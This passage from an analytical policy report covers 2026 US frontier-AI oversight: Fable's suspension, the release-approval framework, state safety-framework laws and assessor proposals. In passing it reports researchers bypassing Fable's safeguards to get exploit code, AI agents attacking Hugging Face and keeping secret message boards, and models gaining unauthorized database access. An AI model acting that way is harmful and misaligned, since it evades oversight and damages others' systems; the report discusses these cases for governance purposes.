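Once the approval system is running, officials can save time by testing a saved copy of a model while training continues, and pausing the run only if they find a problem. They can also agree with the company in advance on which results would trigger a pause, as in Heron's case, so that nobody has to negotiate during the run. A review before release is harder to speed up, because testers need time to attack the finished model.

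None of this would slow a developer in a country without such rules. The AI Futures Project therefore recommends moving from domestic to international pacing as early as possible. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to set common standards and check that companies follow them. Under his proposal, countries without certified regulation could not import advanced chips. This could work while a few countries control the chip supply, but Belfield expects building such institutions may take years or decades.

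## How the US government came to approve releases in 2026

While Congress debated these bills, the Trump administration began deciding when companies could release their most capable models. It had no licensing law, so it relied on export controls and on requests that companies found hard to refuse.

In April, Anthropic gave Mythos, the first model involved, only to selected organisations. Concern that the model could expose flaws in the computer systems of banks, governments and hospitals led to an executive order in June, as Free Malaysia Today's *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* (2026) reported.

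### The order of 2 June

President Trump almost signed a stricter order in May. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), he declined because of concerns about stifling innovation, then signed a very similar text less than two weeks later. The only substantive change cut the government's early access to new models from 90 days to 30.

The final text is Executive Order 14409, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It set up a process with four steps:

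1. Security agencies build a classified set of tests of how capable AI models are at cyber operations.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before giving it to any other "trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure before the public gets the model.

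The tests cover only cyber abilities, so a model that gave excellent instructions for growing a pathogen, or that deceived its developer, would fall outside the process unless it was also good at hacking.

Developers take part voluntarily, and the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But the disclaimer applies to only one section, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

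### Eighteen days without Fable

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Mythos 5 went to a small group of partners for cyber defense, while Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, went to the public. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, the US government, Britain's AISI and private testers together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch.

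At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable's safeguards. Their method made Fable point out software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) that all of them, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, attackers lost almost nothing when Fable was switched off, because they could use other models instead.

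Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but the government has published no evidence against it. Still, the officials' worry was reasonable, because Fable was essentially Mythos with safeguards, and a broader bypass could have given anyone Mythos's abilities. Three days after the launch, nobody could be sure that the Amazon method wouldn't lead to such a bypass.

The choice of legal power is harder to defend. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. A 2018 statute lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation lets it require a licence if there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia.

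The department normally uses letters of this kind to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Applying one to every foreigner was unprecedented. Treating the use of a model over the internet as an export was also new. The department had concluded in three published opinions since 2009 that remote access to software is not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it lacked that power.

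Export controls were also a poor fit for the danger because they restricted access by nationality rather than by risk of misuse. If Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality, it could have kept Fable available to American criminals while cutting off a hospital in Canada.

The government lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, writing that "appropriate safeguards are in place" (Semafor, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). The list covered more than 100 companies and institutions, but *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) noted that it was unclear which ones. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the terms (Washington Examiner, *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*). On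 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks suspicious requests. It stopped the Amazon method in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocked more harmless requests from programmers. Anthropic reported that CAISI researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

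No court ruled on the letter. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its authority, but dropped the case once Fable was back. One of its lawyers, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, complained that the department had acted "without warning, without evidence, and without process". A second challenge would be difficult because Congress exempted most export control decisions from the usual court review of agencies. A company would probably have to show that the department went beyond its statute or violated the Constitution.

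### A request to OpenAI

OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. It showed the government what the model could do, and the government asked it to start with a small group of partners. OpenAI agreed and gave the government their names. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, quotes Sam Altman, who called the change "bad news" when he announced it. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch, and GPT-5.6 went on general release the next day.

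The public accounts mention no legal order to OpenAI. But if the company had refused, the Commerce Department could have sent it a letter like the one it sent Anthropic, and OpenAI would have lost the use of its product during the legal dispute. The Center for American Progress is probably right that this threat made the request work like a licensing requirement.

But the threat depends on the legal theory that remote access is an export, which no court has tested. If a company sued and a judge rejected that theory, the government would immediately lose most of its power over releases.

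### The unpublished framework

The June order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary process. On 4 August, they met Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies to go through it. Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish the resulting framework. It was unclear at the time whether the text was final, though the Center for American Progress says it was reportedly finalized in early August.

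Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, pieced together some of the contents from people familiar with them and from other reports:

- The framework covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and present a national security risk, but it clearly defines neither term.
- Companies submit models when they are nearly ready to launch, and the review takes up to 30 days.
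- Officials from several agencies carry out the review.
- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs access, and the company's own employees have limited use of it.

The limit on employee access is a strength, but it applies late. A company could use a model internally for months, submit it just before launch, and lose access for only the last 30 days.

A company could also leave out from review models it does not intend to sell, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Even a perfect review of GPT-5.6 would not have stopped that attack.

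Open-weight models also appear to fall outside the framework. Their developers would avoid a review, though some fear that customers will prefer closed models with the government's approval. The exemption would also cover open-weight models from Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, which greatly worry US officials.

Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains why companies may feel they have to take part. The tests are classified, so a developer has to ask the government whether its model is covered. The government also helps choose who gets early access, which makes cooperation commercially valuable. A developer could still decline and bet that officials would do nothing, but Reddy thinks this is unlikely after what happened to Anthropic.

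### The September accord and the SI Force

On 29 September, Trump signed an accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the companies promised to adopt internal safety controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and have a committee of directors read the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding". A company that breaks it faces no legal penalty, although according to the text it may make sense to turn the steps into law later.

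That week, Senator Mark Warner tried to pass a bill to create an AI Safety Board that would have had access to new models for 45 days before release. Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that a Republican blocked it. The Senate can pass a bill without a vote by unanimous consent, but a single senator can stop this by objecting.

A few days later, Trump announced a task force to oversee AI, called the Super Intelligence Force or SI Force. (Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.) Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The task force adopted its charter in mid-October and told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super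 Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

On 3 December, the White House published deadlines for the accord. The six companies agreed to hire outside auditors, form internal teams to monitor safety and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors' work has no deadline, so a company could meet the December deadline for hiring them just by signing a contract.

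To stop a release, the government still depends on the June order, export law and the companies' willingness to cooperate, because none of these commitments lets it do so.

### Compared with a licence

The MONITOR Act would put release approval into a statute. The table compares the government's methods of 2026 with a well-designed licensing law.

| | Fable and Mythos | GPT-5.6 | August framework | Licensing law |
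|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power | Export controls, in a new use | None made public | June executive order; voluntary | A statute written for the purpose |
| Standard | "Unacceptable risk" that foreign military intelligence gets access | Not public | Classified cyber tests; other terms reportedly undefined | Published in advance |
| Evidence | Amazon's report, then tests of new safeguards | OpenAI's preview of the model's abilities | Government access to a nearly finished model | Test results and a safety case from the developer |
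| Time | 18 days from letter to withdrawal | 13 days from limited to general release | Up to 30 days | A fixed deadline, perhaps months |
| Appeal | Very limited; one suit, later dropped | No formal decision to challenge | No new rights under the order | Written reasons and court review |

Under the informal system, the government cleared GPT-5.6 in less than two weeks, far less time than a drug review takes. The delays also did not stop companies from releasing better models, since OpenAI released Astra that September. This is some evidence against the claim that any approval requirement would paralyze the industry, although a review that also covered pathogens and loss of control would take longer.

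It is much harder to tell whether the reviews made anyone safer. The government eventually cleared all three models. They may have been safe enough all along, the new safeguards may have fixed the problem, or the officials may have missed something. To judge the tests, outsiders would need to know how often models fail them and what happens to those that pass, and the government has published neither.

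The recall of Fable shows how a vague standard can go wrong. Anthropic argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to bypasses, so recalling models for narrow ones would stop almost all new releases. A licensing law could instead set a standard based on how much more a user can do with the bypass than with tools already on the market. Anthropic proposes this as one of four criteria for grading bypasses, along with how many kinds of attack the bypass allows, how much work an attack still takes, and how easily others could find the method. The Amazon method would have scored close to zero on added capability if Anthropic's tests were right.

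### Speed, secrecy and flexibility

Vance said in September that the administration prefers to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The best argument for its approach is speed. Suppose Fable is worth $20 billion a year more to its users than older models. Switching it off for 18 days then costs about $1 billion. If a broad bypass could lead to $100 billion of damage, the pause is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of that damage by more than one percentage point. Officials could reasonably act on a worrying report before confirming it.

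But this justifies only a short pause. Once tests show that older models can do the same things, keeping the new one off the market prevents very little damage, while the drawbacks of doing so are as great as before. An emergency order should therefore expire within days unless the government produces evidence for extending it.

There is also a good argument for some secrecy. If officials published their cyber tests, attackers would learn what the newest models can do, and developers could train models to pass. Forlini noted that it was unclear whether this was the government's reason. The argument justifies hiding the test questions and results, but the government could still publish which models it reviews, who decides and how long a review takes. It already handles security clearances this way, with public guidelines, secret individual files and a right of appeal for people who are refused.

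Flexibility also helped, since the government could restore defenders' access to Mythos before lifting the other restrictions. A statute can allow this too, by letting the regulator attach conditions to a licence. The informal approach also makes it hard for a company to plan, because it is hard to predict what will happen to its next model. In June the administration shut down two models, but on the day of the September accord Trump promised that the government would not limit AI development or support "guardrails".

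### Favoritism and hidden demands

Critics with very different politics dislike the secrecy. Nolan quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who calls the system a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and fears it will be arbitrary and burdensome. ARI, which wants strong regulation, objects that rules meant to protect the public don't work if only technology companies know them.

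The Center for American Progress worries most about abuse. The government could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other. It could also hold back one company's model while clearing a rival's, or demand changes to a model's political output as a condition of approval. The Center gives no example of officials doing any of this through the release process. But a developer that received such a demand in private would have a strong reason to comply quietly, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that there are none.

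Anthropic's treatment shows why people suspect favoritism. The government shut down its models completely, while OpenAI only had to delay a wider release. The difference may be innocent, because Fable was already on sale when officials received the Amazon report. But the administration was also fighting Anthropic over the company's objections to its models being used for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Earlier in the year, the administration had labeled Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain and told federal agencies to stop using its products. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon hours later, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

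Anthropic, the company hurt most by the June letter, still wants the government to be able to block unsafe models. It asked for a process set out in a statute that would be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress also supports a temporary power to restrict models, if the government must disclose using it, courts can review it and Congress can override it.

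Court review has already made a difference in the supply-chain dispute. After Anthropic sued, the government had to hand over the record behind its decision. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) called that record "slim." A federal appeals court upheld a separate designation under another law in September, so Anthropic has not won the whole dispute. In both cases, judges examined the government's reasons and published their own. No court has ruled on the letter that shut down Fable, and most of what the public knows about the evidence for it comes from Anthropic.

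## Safety plans that developers write for themselves

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large developers to write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks and to report serious incidents. The European Union asks for much the same through a code of practice. A developer that follows its framework does not need permission to release a model, and no American legislature has enacted a licensing requirement for frontier models.

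### From company policy to state law

Companies wrote these plans before any law required them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces the idea to a proposal METR made in 2023 and lists twelve developers that have since published a policy. Many of the promises are conditional. For example, a developer might promise that if a model can guide a novice through growing a pathogen, the company will not release it until outside testers have tried and failed to get around its safeguards.

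In May 2024, leading companies made similar promises in the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, but nobody could fine a company for breaking them. CSIS cites a tracker that graded how well companies had kept the commitments. Anthropic got a B–, and the other leading developers got a C or worse.

After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he commissioned a study of what California should do instead. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) based its principles on "trust but verify", and Newsom signed SB 53 three months later. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into duties that the state can monitor and enforce.

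### What the laws require

The Illinois law closely tracks the definitions, thresholds and structure of the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so its text gives a good picture of all three. In the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, most duties fall on a "large frontier developer". This is a company that has at least started training a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Its framework must describe how it approaches ten subjects, including:

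- the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities
- the safeguards it applies as a result
- its use of outside assessors
- the security of unreleased weights
- the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight

The developer must follow the framework and review it every year. When it releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments and their results. A frontier developer with less revenue can publish little more than the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the company. Large developers also send the state a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. They may redact trade secrets but may not make materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk.

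The table compares the three laws with the EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* is the source for California's deadline and penalty, and CSIS is the source for the EU deadlines.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits a year later | Legal duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
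| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| If life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate limit |
| Outside check | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used one | Optional, with the same disclosure | Yearly audit | Outside evaluation, with exceptions |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

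The EU code is voluntary, but a developer that declines to sign it, as Meta did, must show in some other way that it assesses and reduces systemic risks, as the AI Act requires. Companies that sign must get an outside evaluation unless their model is similar to another that is already considered safe or they cannot find qualified evaluators.

The American penalties are very small for companies of this size. Even the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer takes in $1 million in about 18 hours. SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to 10 per cent of a model's computing cost for a first violation, which means up to $100 million for a model that took $1 billion of computing.

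The American laws may also cover very few models. CSIS, using Epoch AI's estimates from May 2026, counts three models above 10^26 operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Companies keep these figures secret, so the estimates may be far from the true numbers. If the estimates are right, the American laws did not cover most of the models that the EU covered at that time.

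### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

All three state laws leave this decision to the developer. The Illinois text refers to "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" and sets none of its own. The developer must review the "adequacy of mitigations" when it decides whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company, but the text does not define adequacy.

Suppose two developers measure how much their models raise a novice's success rate at a difficult step in growing a pathogen. Developer A's framework requires strict safeguards once the rate doubles, while Developer B's requires them only once it rises tenfold. If each builds a model that triples the rate, A must wait until its safeguards are ready, but B can release its model immediately without breaking the law.

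The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred releases that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), but the amended law has no such bar.

Under the EU code, a developer also defines its own risk tiers and criteria for accepting a risk, but it has to justify them to the European Commission's AI Office. The AI Act requires the developer to reduce systemic risks regardless of what it promises in its framework. The Commission can therefore object that a plan is inadequate, whereas California's attorney general can, for the most part, object only that a company has broken its plan.

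### The first year of SB 53

California's is the only one of the three state laws with a record so far. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study with Scott Singer as lead writer, report that risks that were hypothetical when the law passed have since become documented. For example, models have found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. The study's summary mentions no penalties. (Some contributors have since taken jobs with an interest in the law. One writer is now at Anthropic, one adviser is at OpenAI, and another writer is at the California office that receives the incident reports.)

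Anthropic wrote the Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Having two documents may be sensible, but it lets a company put its cautious promises in the one that has no legal force.

Developers can weaken their own safety plans. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its voluntary policy and dropped an unconditional promise to pause training if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It argued partly that pausing alone could make the world less safe if less careful developers carried on. OpenAI had written in April 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. SB 53 allows a developer to weaken even the framework the law requires, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

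That same month, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model as high-risk for hacking, and the Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment, which were missing. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. Safety frameworks are hard to enforce when the companies that write them also interpret them.

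**Gaps in incident coverage.** SB 53 did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article on the news site Mission Local. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake. In the Illinois text, which illustrates the problem, a loss of control or the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model can count without an injury, but only on the same narrow terms as in the FRONTIER Act.

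California sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. The suit accuses OpenAI of carelessness, but SB 53 contains no general duty to be careful.

The public still can't tell how many incidents companies reported in 2026. California's emergency office will begin publishing yearly summaries in 2027, without naming the companies. The first Illinois summary is due by January 2029.

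### The case for letting developers write the plan

Legislators face what Ziosi and colleagues call an evidence dilemma. If they act too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait, they may expose the public to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by making companies disclose evidence that can inform later laws. Developers design the precautions because they have most of the expertise, and the government gets some power to check their claims.

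The evidence will be more useful if governments share it. New York's law creates an oversight office. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that the office could pass confidential reports to other states through a platform that financial regulators already use.

Plans written by companies can also change faster than statutes. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, compares the three state laws and concludes that mandatory transparency is the right place to start, because prescriptive rules can't keep up with the technology. The Hugging Face attack supports this argument. Few legislators in 2025 would have thought to require developers to look for secret message boards among their AI agents, but a developer could add that check to its framework within days of reading METR's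 report.

The cost is also low. If a company pays 20 people $500,000 each to maintain its framework and write reports, it spends $10 million a year, or 2 per cent of revenue for the smallest company with the full duties. Delaying a leading model by a month would cost far more. This probably helps explain why OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, now supports this kind of law. Writing for OpenAI in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane says the three state laws are moving the country towards a common baseline.

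These are good arguments for such a law, but they don't show that it is enough. A state can require disclosure, which is inexpensive and informative, and also set some limits of its own.

### Complying with a poor plan

The main objection is that a developer can obey the law and still be dangerous if its plan is bad enough. Developer B, with its tenfold threshold, is an example.

Penalising developers for breaking their promises also encourages them to make vaguer ones. Suppose Developer A promises to delay any model that completes more than 40 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, while Developer B promises to "consider appropriate safeguards" for models with strong hacking abilities. Each builds a model that completes 60 per cent of the tasks and releases it the next day. A has broken its framework and may have to pay $1 million, while B has probably complied with its own.

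Even a clear promise helps only if someone finds out when a company breaks it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly concludes that the law provides only "disclosure of intent", but managing catastrophic risk requires verified compliance.

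Late amendments to California's AI law limited who qualifies for its whistleblower protections, according to Winshell (2025) in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The special protections in the Illinois law cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains a server and notices AI agents leaving notes on it might not qualify, and would then have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. New York's legislators removed all whistleblower protections from the RAISE Act, according to CSIS.

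A company's own plan also doesn't bind its competitors. Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, published before New York amended the bill, argued that developers feel pressure to skip safety steps when their rivals do, and that minimum standards would remove that pressure. Anthropic's change of policy in February fits this argument well. A company may reasonably refuse to take a burdensome precaution alone, even if it would accept the same precaution if everyone had to take it.

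### Minimum standards for frameworks

One remedy is to let companies keep writing their frameworks but have the government decide what every framework must achieve. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint for a federal law, distinguishes compliance (whether a developer follows its framework) from adequacy (whether the framework is good enough). The state laws deal mainly with compliance.

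The blueprint would cover developers that have begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each framework would have to address five kinds of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons
- cyberattacks
- the automation of AI research
- harmful manipulation, such as large influence campaigns
- autonomy, including misalignment and loss of control

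For each risk, the developer would explain how it tests for the risk and why those tests are sufficient. It would also have to state which model behavior or test results will trigger a response, and at what point it will notify the government. A promise to "consider appropriate safeguards" would fail because it contains no such threshold.

A federal regulator would then set minimum standards and review them periodically. Developers would contribute evidence, but the regulator would decide. If one company showed that a stronger precaution was feasible, the regulator could require it of everyone, even if it went beyond average industry practice. A developer could no longer respond to a competitor's carelessness by lowering its standards below the minimum.

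California may do something similar. On 18 November, it published recommendations that the state, not the companies, should set baseline standards for AI developers, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The recommendations also cover wider incident reporting and independent testing during training, development and deployment. The outside advisers included Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the paper comparing AI alignment to an incomplete contract. Less than three weeks later, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would strengthen SB 53. Mowshowitz strongly endorses the bill, assuming legislators fix some technical problems, and expects it to pass in similar form.

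The July version of the FRONTIER Act also calls for federal minimum requirements for frameworks, but assessors would still use its flawed cost-benefit test.

### Does anyone know what to require?

The strongest objection to these proposals is that nobody knows what the standards should be. The Institute for Security and Technology raised a similar objection to OpenAI's blueprint, and it also applies to ARI's. No one has data showing whether strict safeguards should start when a novice's success rate doubles or when it triples. If the regulator guesses wrong, developers may do only what the standard requires.

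This is a good argument against writing numbers into a statute now, but a much weaker one against minimum standards in general. A regulator could now require the precautions that don't depend on measuring a model's abilities, since inspectors can already check them. It could also require every framework to state a measurable threshold, without choosing the threshold itself, and make developers announce any change before they rely on it. Developers would then gain much less from making vague promises.

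Published frameworks can help the regulator set thresholds. Suppose four developers use the same test and set their thresholds at a twofold, threefold, threefold and tenfold increase in a novice's success rate. The regulator doesn't know which is right, but it can ask the fourth developer to explain why its threshold is so much higher than the others. If the explanation is poor, a threefold limit would be a reasonable first standard. This works only if the developers use the same test, so a common test may be the most useful first requirement.

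ARI would also forbid the regulator from ever lowering the level of safety it requires. That prevents the government from giving in to industry pressure, but a developer that expects its strictest promise to become a permanent rule for the whole industry may promise less. The regulator may also struggle to correct a mistake. The blueprint would let it relax a technical requirement if the public stayed equally safe, but the regulator would have to prove this with the same poor measurements that led to the mistake.

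A better rule would make each numerical standard expire after two years unless the regulator renewed it and published its evidence. ARI's whole scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Nine years is much too long to keep a bad threshold when models change every few months.

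## Auditors and government evaluators

Someone has to judge whether a developer's safety plan is good enough and whether its models behave as the plan assumes. The developer knows the models best, but it may have billions of dollars at stake in releasing them. Proposals for a more neutral judge differ mainly over whether the judge should work for the government and what should happen if the plan or the models fall short.

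| Proposal | Who would judge | What a bad result could lead to |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Private assessors with a government licence | A published report, or an emergency order if a catastrophe is imminent |
| SAFE AI draft, December 2026 | Government evaluators inside the company | An order blocking the model |
| OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | CAISI, alongside certified private assessors | Published findings; the developer still decides |
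| Ball's certification plan, 2025 | Private certifiers under government oversight | No protection from certain lawsuits |
| S. 2938, September 2025 | Testers in a Department of Energy program | A report to the developer and advice to Congress |

### The FRONTIER Act's private assessors

The bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July would require two outside checks. Large frontier developers would hire an auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own safety frameworks. Very large ones would also have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO) to judge whether the framework and the company's practices were good enough under the bill's cost-benefit standard. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, the June draft would have required large developers to use an IVO twice a year.

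To get a licence, an organisation would submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications, and how it would keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary of Commerce would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that "every element" of the plan was adequate to ensure acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk. The second requirement is demanding because the field has no agreed methods.

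Once a developer had retained an IVO, the process would run as follows:

1. The developer gives the IVO the unredacted records, staff and systems it reasonably needs. The developer may set narrow security rules, but the IVO's report must describe any material limit on its access.
2. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot hold back an unwelcome one.
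3. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO in writing what it has done, or intends to do, about the recommended corrections.
4. Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether this is enough.
5. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary that includes the IVO's opinion. It also publishes a redacted copy of the report.

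If new information overturns an earlier favorable finding, the IVO must report this within seven days. If the IVO determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Commerce Secretary, who can consider an emergency order. The Under Secretary can also require an extra assessment at any time, for example to check whether another assessor reaches the same result.

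This procedure is weakest after a critical report. A developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to reply, but the section on verification sets no penalty for a developer that replies on time and says it intends to change nothing. The Under Secretary's regulations must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", so they might close this gap, but it would be safer for Congress to close it in the statute.

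The IVO also does not have to approve each model before release. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available in July 2026 and released Astra in September, so two leading models could reach the public between six-monthly reports.

The process would also start slowly, and the duty to retain an IVO would never begin if no applicant qualified for a licence. Suppose Congress passed the bill in March 2027 and the Under Secretary finished the licensing rules on time, in September. If the first IVO got its licence in January 2028, the developers could wait until January 2029 to retain one, and the first report might not arrive until that summer.

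Trahan's November revision counts self-improvement as a catastrophic risk, so the assessors would presumably also have to judge how well a developer controls AI that helps build its successors. The revision leaves stronger state laws in place, as Hashim and colleagues point out, so a state could demand stricter audits. The full text may still change the July deadlines.

### Who chooses and pays the assessor

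Under the July text, the developer hires its own IVO, so an IVO that writes harsh reports may lose its client to a more lenient IVO.

Accounting has long had this problem. Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit, and approved accounts that hid large debts. Enron collapsed the next year. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a board to inspect auditors and banning them from selling many other services to the companies they audit.

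*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Those auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then cut their pollution.

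Smoke measurements are much easier to repeat than judgments about catastrophic risk, so random checks might work less well for AI. But the choice of assessor matters more, because a lenient judgment is harder to expose.

Fathom, which supports the FRONTIER Act, likes that several licensed verifiers would compete. They could improve their methods without waiting for Congress, and the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved unreliable in practice. This is an advantage over writing one test into a statute. However, verifiers that depend on developers for their income may compete by being lenient, and their poor work might not be discovered until after a catastrophe.

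The market for verifiers may also be tiny. By the estimates CSIS used, only xAI and OpenAI had trained models above 10^26 operations as of May 2026. Competing verifiers could have started with two possible clients, and losing one might have put a firm out of business.

The July bill would partly address this. It would require the Under Secretary to write conflict-of-interest rules and require IVOs to report their funding sources. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report every year on whether there were enough IVOs and whether they were independent. The bill expressly forbids developers to make payment for the annual compliance audit depend on its results, but the section on IVOs contains no such ban and leaves the question to the regulations.

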